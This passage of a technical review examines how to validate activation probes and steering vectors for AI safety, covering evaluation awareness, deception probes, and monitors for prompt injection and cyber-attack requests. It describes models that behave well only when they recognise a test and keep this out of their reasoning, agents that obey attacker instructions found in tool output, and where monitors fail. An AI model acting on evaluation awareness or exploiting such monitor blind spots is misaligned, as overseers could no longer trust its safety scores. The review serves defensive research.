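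By this standard, some of Noël's framings are questionable. The agent framing describes a multi-step job, while the chat framing describes a private exchange that nobody is recording. Contrasting a monitored trial with each of them gives two directions that differ in privacy and kind of work as well as in wording. Close paraphrases would probably produce a smaller framing effect. But researchers do choose among situations this different, and the method gives them no rule for choosing. Noël acknowledges that the 36 pairs are a designed set, not a sample of what researchers write.

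Results from prompt sets that researchers actually used support the same conclusion. The six directions that Nguyen and colleagues tested on a single model differed by up to 0.187 in AUROC, while the published scores of the four Qwen2.5 models differed by up to 0.102. However, the six directions differ in more than wording, and the highest-scoring one was estimated partly from the dataset it was tested on.

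The scoring items also limit this result, because format alone separates them almost perfectly. A direction's score can therefore depend on how closely its framing resembles a multiple-choice question. Framings might agree better on a test set that pairs every format with every context. The low reliability applies to this combination of directions and items, and does not show that models lack a stable representation of being tested.

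### Instructions for deception probes

Wording also affected the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues more than any other choice, and it mattered just as much in a larger model. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used as replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
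| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Each column covers one model, so these percentages measure how much the instructions affect a detector's performance, not whether they change the ranking of models, which was Noël's question. The percentages also depend on how widely each choice varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs, covering white lies, bluffs, forgery and much else, but compared only three layers of the Gemma model. A wider range of layers could have raised the percentage for layer choice.

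Each fact appears once with the honest instruction and once with the deceptive one, so its content cancels and only the instructions differ between the classes. Changing the instructions would therefore change the direction, whether or not the direction had anything to do with intent. This is a simpler explanation of the result than the one they give, which is that the probes detect an intention to deceive instead of the content of a reply.

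Choosing instructions for a particular kind of deception improved detection. The standard pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the pair that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Picking the best pair separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797. On one part of MASK, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

The 0.797 is too high as an estimate for new data, because the best pair was chosen using the same test scores. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a pair on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 deception types on the other half. The chosen pair came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so part of the gain is real. They also generated a dataset for each type of deception, and the matching probe was among the best three in eight of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance.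 An organisation that knows which kind of lie concerns it can therefore benefit from matching the instructions to it, but this is far from dependable.

### Different vectors with similar effects

For steering, wording seems to matter much less. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But vectors from all seven types moved the model towards the intended answer on average, and no type was clearly best. Braun also reports in a thesis that the types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

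The lowest cosines are partly due to where the analyst reads the activation. If the prompt has a filled-in answer, the analyst reads the activation at the answer. If not, the analyst reads it at the last token before the answer would appear. The model performs different computations at these two positions. The three most similar prompt types all had a filled-in answer, and the cosines among them ranged from 0.61 to 0.86.

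Different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose that only the first coordinate affects the model's answer in a given test. Adding (1, 2, 0) or (1, 0, 2) then changes the answer equally, even though the two vectors have a cosine of only 0.2, because they differ only in coordinates that have no effect in this test.

The same two directions can detect the concept equally well on one test set without being interchangeable. If the concept shifts the first coordinate by 4 and every coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 1, both have an AUROC of 0.90. But they make different mistakes, because most of the noise in each score comes from a coordinate that the other direction ignores. Their average, (1, 1, 1), reaches 0.95. If the positive examples in new data are also 3 lower on the second coordinate, perhaps because of a new format, the first direction drops to 0.26 while the second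 stays at 0.90.

Whether a low cosine matters therefore depends on the claim. It does not undermine the claim that a vector steers a model towards certain answers, provided that the analyst tests the effect on those answers. Braun and colleagues measured only multiple-choice answers in one format, so their vectors might still differ in their effects on free text or in their side effects.

For a detector, the correlation between two directions' scores on realistic data is more informative than their cosine, because it reflects how activations vary in that data. Natarajan and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 among six probes whose instructions described different kinds of deception, including evasion, forgery and white lies. An operator could probably swap one of these probes for another without much effect on which replies trigger an alarm. Scores from the other probes were much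 less correlated, and the counterfeiting probe resembled none of the rest.

A low cosine between directions found with different wordings is a serious problem for the claim that either one is the model's representation of a concept. Two directions with a cosine of 0.27 are 74 degrees apart, so at least one of them must be 37 degrees or more from the supposed true direction (a cosine of 0.80 or less), however precisely the analyst estimated both. In an ablation experiment, removing one of the two directions from the activations leaves 96% of the other's length. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be using the concept along a direction that the analyst would have found with different wording.

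Comparisons between models require different framings to rank the models in the same order. Two framings could give nearly perpendicular directions in every model and still produce identical rankings, in which case the low cosine would not affect the comparison. Noël's framings produced different rankings, which an analyst can discover only by scoring every model under several framings.

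## Testing whether a steering effect is real and carries over

An analyst tests a detector by comparing its scores with labels, but tests a steering vector by running the model with and without it and comparing the outputs. This adds two ways to go wrong: the analyst can tune the vector's strength, as well as its layer, on the test prompts, and even a meaningless vector can change the output if its norm is large enough.

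### Steerability

Before 2024, most steering studies reported only an average effect, on prompts similar to those used to compute the vector. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on individual inputs, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 40 datasets of two-option questions, using separate data to estimate the vector, select the layer and test the effect. The best layer on the selection data hardly varied between datasets, so they used one fixed layer per model.

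Their measure starts from the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Let m(λ) be the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer when the vector has strength λ. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Because these strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

s = Σ λ m(λ) / Σ λ² = Σ λ m(λ) / 7

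The slope can be positive even if no answer changes. Suppose m is −3 without steering and the slope is 1. At full strength m is −1.5, so the probability of the intended answer rises from 5% to 18%, and the other answer is still more likely.

An average slope can also hide opposite effects. If half the inputs have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1, even though the vector pushes half of them the wrong way. In several of the 40 datasets, close to half the inputs were pushed the wrong way.

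Part of the variation came from the position of the answer. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the intended answer was "A" or "B" so that the vector would not simply encode a preference for one letter, but the slope still depended on the letter. The vector worked better when the intended answer was "B" in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was "A" in one about self-awareness. Randomisation balances the letters in the average that produces the vector, but the model can still respond differently to the vector in each position, so an analyst has to report the effect for each position separately. Answer position still left much of the variation in many datasets unexplained.

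### Choosing the layer and strength

A sweep over 30 layers and ten strengths gives 300 settings, and the best of their results on the test prompts is inflated, just as a best-layer AUROC is. How much this matters depends on the size of the effect compared with the noise.

Heidari and colleagues steered models along their evaluation-awareness direction on 1,000 prompts from MASK. A language model then rated each output from 0 to 3 for signs that the steered model knew it was being tested. They report the largest rise in the average rating across all layers and steering strengths, measured on the same prompts used to pick that setting. The rise was about 0.7 for the final 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Before steering, nearly all the ratings were zero, so an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error below 0.01. If 100 settings had no real effect,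 the best of them would typically show a rise of about 0.02. Picking the best setting therefore cannot explain these results, although fresh prompts would give a better estimate of the size of the effect.

Smaller effects need a separate selection set. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compares five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each method, it searches every second layer in the middle of the model and, if the method adds a vector, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. It keeps the setting that does best on validation data. It also discards any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Without such a filter, a search for the largest effect can favour settings that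 damage the model.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) selected steering layers and strengths using the StrategyQA question set and held-out WildChat prompts, then measured the effect on 14 datasets. Thirteen of these came from sources they had not used for selection, so the experiment also tests whether the settings work on prompts from new sources.

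### A rerun on new items

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides a rare comparison of the same steering experiment with and without a data split. It studies cues, which are hints towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". A model caves when it gives the answer the cue suggests.

They steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training as an assistant and seldom caves when a prompt is in chat format. They computed two vectors from prompts without cues. One was the average activation of a version fine-tuned as an assistant minus the base model's average on the same prompts. The other was the base model's average activation with eight ordinary chat turns before the prompt minus its average without them.

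In the original run, Gupta and colleagues computed and tested both vectors on all 240 items. For the rerun, which they specified in advance, they computed the vectors on a random half of the items and tested them on the other 120. The table shows the share of cued prompts on which the model followed the cue.

| Vector added to the base model | Original run, best layer | Rerun, layer 12 | Rerun, layer 14 |
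|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned minus base | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| With chat turns minus without | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.21–0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The unsteered model caved on 0.18 of the new items. The first vector's effect did not shrink. The second vector's best result fell from 0.65 to 0.62, a drop smaller than the standard error of about 0.04 for 120 items. Overlap between estimation and test items had evidently contributed little. This is plausible because each vector compares activations on the same prompts, so most of their content cancels, and adding one constant vector leaves little room to memorise particular items.

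Some leakage remained in the rerun. Of the 120 test items, 45 shared their question with an estimation item that had a different cue. But even if the model caved on all 45, it must have caved on the other 75 at a rate of about 0.79 to reach 0.87 overall. The steering strength also came from the original run, which used all the items, though greater strengths had never increased caving in that run.

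It is less certain what the vector does. Caving here means answering a cued prompt with the suggested option, whether or not the model would have answered correctly without the cue. On the same items without cues, the steered model was right 40% of the time and the fine-tuned model 79%. The vector therefore reproduces the fine-tuned model's rate of caving but not its accuracy.

### Random vectors of the same length

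A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. To separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the push, the analyst draws a random vector g, gives it the length of the real intervention and repeats the experiment with

r = α‖v‖ · g / ‖g‖

A vector from shuffled labels is usually shorter than the real vector because it lacks the true difference between the classes, so it needs the same rescaling. The random vectors also need the same tuning. If the real vector is tested at 300 settings and the best is kept, each random vector should be tested and selected the same way.

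Gupta and colleagues tested only one random direction, and it left caving at its unsteered level. The contrast with 0.87 is large, but one draw cannot show how much the effects of random directions vary. Under the p-value formula for null runs, reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 draws.

Random vectors are also a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so it may barely change anything the model uses. A vector from a related but different contrast is a stronger control. Gupta and colleagues recomputed the difference between the fine-tuned and base models on general prompts instead of multiple-choice questions. The resulting vector had a cosine of about 0.7 with the original but raised caving only to 0.28. This result is better evidence than the random-vector control that the effect depends on something specific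 to answering multiple-choice questions.

### Transfer to other prompts and datasets

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, in the system prompt or before the question. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the modified ones (rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was weaker. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation was weak, but it is a limitation because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

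Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied transfer with three newer models. They gave the models questions with a cue towards a wrong answer and tried to steer them to mention the cue in their written reasoning. Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The table shows this model's results with a cue that attributes the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. Hidden use is the share of cue-matching answers whose reasoning did not mention the cue.

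| Dataset | Began to mention the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Hidden use, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31%, 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33%, 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39%, 37% |

On GPQA, nearly as many responses got worse as improved, which suggests that the vector mostly changed which responses mentioned the cue. The net change has a 90% interval of plus or minus nine points, so it could be zero. Counting only the responses that improved would make the GPQA result look almost as good as the MMLU result. On the two smaller models, the effect was mostly near zero.

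A vector's effect depended much more on the setting where it was applied than on the setting it came from. Across pairs of datasets, a vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on its source dataset. Some of the 0.97 reflects shared noise, because both effects were measured with the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. When Nguyen, Cox and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation was 0.75. For pairs of cues, the same split lowered it from 0.87 to 0.41. They attribute the remaining gap to the small size of the halves.

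They interpret this as broad transfer, but perhaps adding almost any vector of this size makes the 12-billion-parameter model mention cues more often on MMLU. Two other results fit the second explanation. Four ways of building the vector had nearly the same effect on MMLU (24 to 28 points), although vectors from two of them were almost perpendicular to the others when compared on GPQA. Tripling the strength from 2.5 to 7.5 also left the net change at 28 points. Testing random vectors of the same length on the same questions would distinguish the two explanations.

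Nguyen, Cox and colleagues steered at the layer where a probe best predicted mentions of the cue on the test questions. This probably did not inflate the steering effect much, because the probe's AUROC was unrelated to that effect. But each dataset got a different layer, so the layer could explain differences between datasets. The dataset is the more likely cause, because the BBH vector, applied at layer 3, also worked on MMLU, whose own vector was applied at layer 10.

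Steering that changes one property may not change the behaviour that property predicts. Gupta and colleagues found that models cave less often when they are more confident of the right answer, but this relationship did not hold consistently under steering. In 13 settings across four model families, steering changed confidence without much loss of accuracy. Higher confidence went with less caving in seven of them and more in six.

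### Side effects

A vector can have its intended effect and still make the model worse in other ways, so an analyst also has to measure behaviour the vector was not supposed to change. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues checked whether steering made the model follow the cues more often, which would also give it more cues to mention. They found that it did not, with the rate changing by at most four points on any dataset. Accuracy fell by at most seven points with the professor cue, and repetitive or incoherent responses became two to three points more common on average.

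Siu and colleagues make such checks systematic. They steer a model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then test it on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y′ the score after it, their two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = square root of the average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets

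Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.125. Entanglement measures how much steering changes everything else, in either direction.

Every method had substantial side effects. Suppressing refusal often harmed moral judgement, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Testing only for hallucination, or checking that the text was still fluent, would miss these changes.

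Entanglement is calculated from squared changes, so noise alone makes it positive. Two independent runs on 100 yes-or-no questions would typically differ in accuracy by about 0.07 if the true accuracy were 50%. Random vectors also help here by showing how much entanglement to expect from a push with no particular meaning.

### Sufficiency and necessity

If adding a direction changes a behaviour, the direction is sufficient to produce the change, but this does not show that the model normally uses it. To test whether the direction is necessary, the analyst removes it and checks whether the behaviour weakens. The refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues passed both tests.

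A direction can pass the first test and fail the second, as in this invented example. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, the second coordinate reflects length, and confounded data have produced the direction (1, 3). Adding twice this vector raises the first coordinate by 2, which changes the behaviour. But if two prompts differ only in the concept, by (1, 0), they still differ by (0.9, −0.3) after the direction is ablated, so 90% of the difference in the first coordinate remains.

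The choice of test prompts matters here as much as it does for detection. If the test prompts also differ in length, as in the estimation data, their difference is (1, 3) and ablating the direction removes all of it. The direction then seems necessary, although most of it represents length.

A 2026 forum post proposes ablation as a standard check for safety probes. The author estimated directions for refusal and for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and reports that adding the directions changed behaviour in every case but that removing them often did not.

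| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Failed (behaviour rose 3 points) | Worked |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Worked | No clear effect |
| Mistral, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The author blames variation within each class, such as differences in formality, that is correlated with the label, and proposes removing the direction of greatest within-class variation before recomputing the difference of means. The analyst keeps the old direction if its cosine with the new one is at least 0.8, and otherwise uses the new one. The analyst then ablates the chosen direction at every token and accepts it only if the 95% interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. For Gemma 2, the change was a rise of 3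 points with the old direction and a fall of 17 points with the new one.

The rule gave the right result in all 22 cases, accepting 17 directions and rejecting five. But the author chose the cutoff of 0.8 using those same cases, so the rule still needs testing on other concepts and models. The post also reports that every direction had an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists 0.49 for one Mistral direction.

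A failed ablation does not prove that a direction is irrelevant. The model may hold the same information along other directions, as Boxo and colleagues found for deception, or later layers may restore what the analyst removed. A successful ablation can mislead as well, because setting the component to zero may produce activations that the model never has in normal use. One of the methods in *SteeringSafety* avoids this by setting the component to its average over the negative examples:

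h − (û · h)û + (û · μ₋)û

Ablation needs its own control because an activation's component along a random direction is so small that removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer comparison is to ablate a direction along which the component is about as large as it is along the concept direction.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Developers have reason to steer against evaluation awareness because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its safety scores are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, and the problem may not show in its written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and its predecessor 12.5%. Yet Opus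 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older model.

Steering a model towards believing it is in real use can produce misleading results in two ways. If harmful behaviour increases, the model may have been behaving well because it thought it was being tested, or the vector may have weakened its safety training. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from unrelated contrasts help distinguish these explanations. If nothing changes, the vector may have failed to remove the model's awareness of being tested.

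Donnelly and colleagues can check for that failure because they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They also trained it to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. They then steered the model with a direction from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

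| Test data | No steering | Vector towards evaluation | Vector towards deployment | Prompt denying an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The vector nearly eliminated the sign of evaluation awareness on harmful requests and ordinary conversations, but left it in nine out of ten answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. A developer who steered a model on such questions and saw no change in behaviour therefore could not conclude that awareness had no influence. A sentence in the prompt denying that this was an evaluation worked much better than the vector, but the model may have stopped showing the sign because of that sentence while still recognising the question as a test.

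The same direction was a poor detector. Just before the model began to reason, the direction predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.49 on three of four datasets, and 0.93 on the fourth, BBH, where the prompt's first word predicts the sign almost perfectly. Donnelly and colleagues also built a direction from the single pair of sentences in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which contrasts a real user conversation with one simulated for testing. This direction did no better overall, although a direction that fails in a Qwen model might still work in Claude.

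Steering results also need repeating after further training. Anthropic reports in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that in Olmo 3, the evaluation-awareness direction hardly moved after the first stage of fine-tuning (the cosine between later stages was at least 0.998), but the effect of steering along it grew at each stage and became concentrated in fewer layers. A layer and strength chosen for one checkpoint may therefore not suit the next.

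## From a held-out score to an alarm

A probe can have a high held-out AUROC without leakage and still fail as an alarm. The label may not match the outcome the operator wants to prevent, and a score that ranks examples well overall may have no useful threshold.

### Harmful requests and harmful answers

Many safety probes detect harmful requests, but a model can identify a request as harmful and refuse it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. Their probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score (0.998), and a separate probe for unsafe answers correctly gave it a low one (0.069).

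Refusals are common enough for this difference to matter. Half of the 1,000 requests in their later study were harmful, but Llama in chat format gave only 49 unsafe answers. Suppose all 49 were answers to harmful requests. A perfect detector of harmful requests would then raise 500 alarms, 451 of them for requests the model had handled safely. Its AUROC for unsafe answers would still be 0.76, even though it could not distinguish the harmful requests that led to unsafe answers from those that did not.

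Testing on harmful requests alone removes this advantage. The probe for unsafe answers, which reads only the prompt, still had an AUROC of 0.973 for Llama and at least 0.810 for the other three models. It therefore predicts more than whether the request is harmful. If a model refuses some topics more reliably than others, the probe may rely on the kind of harm. In that case, it would work only until further training changed what the model refuses.

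The labels in this study came from safety judges (language models that rate text for safety), which can disagree. On conversations that tested sycophancy, Llama Guard's agreement with two larger judges was only 0.24 and 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two larger judges agreed with each other at 0.80. A probe's AUROC can therefore depend heavily on which judge supplied the labels.

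### What the probe has to beat

A probe is worth adding only if it improves on the available alternatives. In earlier experiments with flawed splits, Li and colleagues first compared their probes with a detector that searches the model's reply for 16 patterns typical of refusals. The probes' AUROC was about 0.39 higher on average, but the pattern search was worse than chance, at 0.312 to 0.487. In the case with the largest gap, the probe scored 0.923 and the pattern search 0.312. Reversing the sign of the pattern search's score would have raised its AUROC to 0.688 and cut the gap from 0.611 to 0.235.

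The probes scored 0.018 higher than the best single safety judge on harmful requests and 0.010 lower on unsafe answers. Li and colleagues chose both the probes and the judge after seeing the results. This favoured the probes, because they picked the best of three kinds of probe for each model but used the same judge for all four models. With the best judge for each model, the probes would have trailed by about 0.02 on unsafe answers. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

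Mistakes in the comparator can also create a lead for the probe. In one analysis, Li and colleagues had reversed the sign of a judge's score, which gave the judge an AUROC of 0.150 and the probe a lead of 0.818. After the correction, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's lead was 0.030.

This comparison should also include text-only baselines. In tests that changed the model's persona, response length predicted the outcome on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe.

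### A high AUROC with no detections

AUROC takes every threshold into account, including many that would raise too many alarms. Suppose that 8% of harmless examples score above every harmful one, and the other 92% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless examples detects none of the harmful ones.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something close to this in practice. An agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. Monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction just after it received that output. Gao ran each task ten times and set the monitors' thresholds on separate tasks.

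One monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the attacker at least once. At 10%, it caught four. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such tasks in advance, so the sample was two short. Still, a result of zero out of 38 would be unlikely if the true detection rate were above about 9%.

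Gao had better results on two other problems. The table compares monitors that use only text and other visible information with monitors that also use activations.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC with activations | Caught at 5% setting, without and with activations | Caught at 10% setting, without and with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 38%, 64% | 67%, 74% |
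| Refusals | 0.935 | 61%, 72% | 74%, 78% |
| Following an attacker's instruction | 0.799 | 5%, 3% | 58%, 58% |

On the first two problems, activations helped most at the stricter setting. Even there, monitors with an AUROC above 0.93 missed more than a quarter of the cases.

AUROC and detection can also move in opposite directions. When Gao trained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is only an illustration, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

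### False alarms per attempt and per task

An agent may attempt a task several times, and each attempt is a chance for a false alarm. If each of n safe attempts has an independent probability p of triggering one, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 attempts, it is 64%. To keep the rate for ten attempts at 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.5%.

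Attempts at the same task are rarely independent. If the false alarm rate is 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts ranges from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. An analyst therefore has to measure the rate for the unit the operator will review or block, whether that is an attempt or a task.

Gao accounted for this by calibrating on the highest score among each task's safe attempts. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10% still produced rates of 18.7% for a monitor that reads the last token's activation, 20.0% for a text-based monitor, and 20.0% for the two combined. The last-token monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 calibration tasks, so about 5% of similar new tasks should exceed it, but 14 of the 75 test tasks did. Gao calculates that the probability of a result this high would be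 0.0017 if the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution.

The two sets of tasks therefore probably differed in a way that affected the scores. The problem was not specific to activations, because the text-based monitor had it too. An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised false alarms on 14% of the tasks that used the messaging app Slack, but on only 3% of tasks overall.

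### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A calibration set can also be too small. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores happened to fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the analyst needs

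0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The minimum for a 5% threshold is therefore 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% threshold, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Ten attempts at each of six tasks would not be enough for a 5% threshold, because they provide only six independent cases.

A threshold based on the minimum number of cases is higher than necessary. New harmless cases would exceed the highest of 59 scores only about 1.7% of the time on average, so the monitor would miss some harmful cases that a true 5% threshold would catch. More data allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. For the refusal monitor, Gao had 372 cases and could use the twelfth-highest score, which new harmless cases would exceed about 3.2% of the time on average.

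In a separate test on browser agents, the monitor's AUROC was 0.874. But Gao had only 23 independent harmless groups for calibration, too few even for a 10% threshold, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

An analyst without enough calibration data might set the threshold on the test set, which is leakage. If the analyst chooses the threshold that flags 5% of the harmless test examples, the reported false-alarm rate will be 5% regardless of the rate on new data. If Gao had done this for the 10% setting, the excess false alarms would have gone unnoticed.

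Tuning the threshold for accuracy on the test set inflates the accuracy too. On 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the best threshold for a meaningless score gives an average accuracy of about 56% instead of 50%.

### Thresholds on new traffic

A threshold depends on the harmless examples used to set it, and curated datasets can be a poor substitute for real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. A logistic regression probe on Llama 2 then raised false alarms on 19.8% of real user prompts from ToxicChat. Recalibrating on real traffic brought false alarms closer to the target, but it also showed that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain kinds.

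Recalibration cannot help if harmful and harmless requests get similar scores. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this in five models with difference-of-means directions computed from AdvBench's harmful requests and Alpaca's harmless instructions. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The directions separated AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999.

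Schwarz then applied the same directions and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic, but one is for harmful help and the other is for legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The detectors still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, with the Llama detector blocking 69 of 70.

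The harmful request scored higher than its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this does not guarantee a usable threshold. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair and 5 and 4 in another, a threshold low enough to catch the harmful 5 also flags the harmless 8. Even when Schwarz refitted the threshold on other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

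Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models Schwarz tested this way, so the problem lay at least partly in the training data, as it did with the harmful-request probes of Wang and colleagues. But no choice of threshold or training set would let a monitor determine whether a user who claims to have permission to test a system really has it.

### The Gemini probes

Google's work on Gemini is the most detailed account of preparing probes for a large commercial model. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 short prompts and conversations, using activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting the thresholds. They tested the probes on several kinds of input absent from training, such as coding sessions of up to a million tokens.

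The table compares two of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each input. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. The selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
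| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

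The linear probe is the closest of these to a concept direction. It missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Another version, which used the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.7% of those attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training setup for larger probes, so a better-trained linear probe might do somewhat better.

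This evaluation covers one kind of misuse, cyber attacks, and only the user's input, so it does not test whether a probe can detect a harmful answer or a problem while the model is writing. The figures come from test datasets, not from the deployed system. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### An imperfect probe as a first filter

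A probe with many false alarms can still be useful if it only selects inputs for a closer look. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, and a probe flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of its 50,850 alarms are for attacks. If a language model then checks only the flagged requests, and flags 90% of the attacks among them and 1% of the harmless ones, it catches 810 attacks and raises about 500 false alarms.

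Running the language model on all million requests would catch 900 attacks but raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, at about 20 times the cost. This comparison assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. In practice, the language model may misclassify the same security questions as the probe, which would make the benefit smaller.

A filter should have a lower threshold than a probe that blocks requests by itself, because a false alarm from the filter triggers one extra check, while an attack it misses never reaches the second stage.

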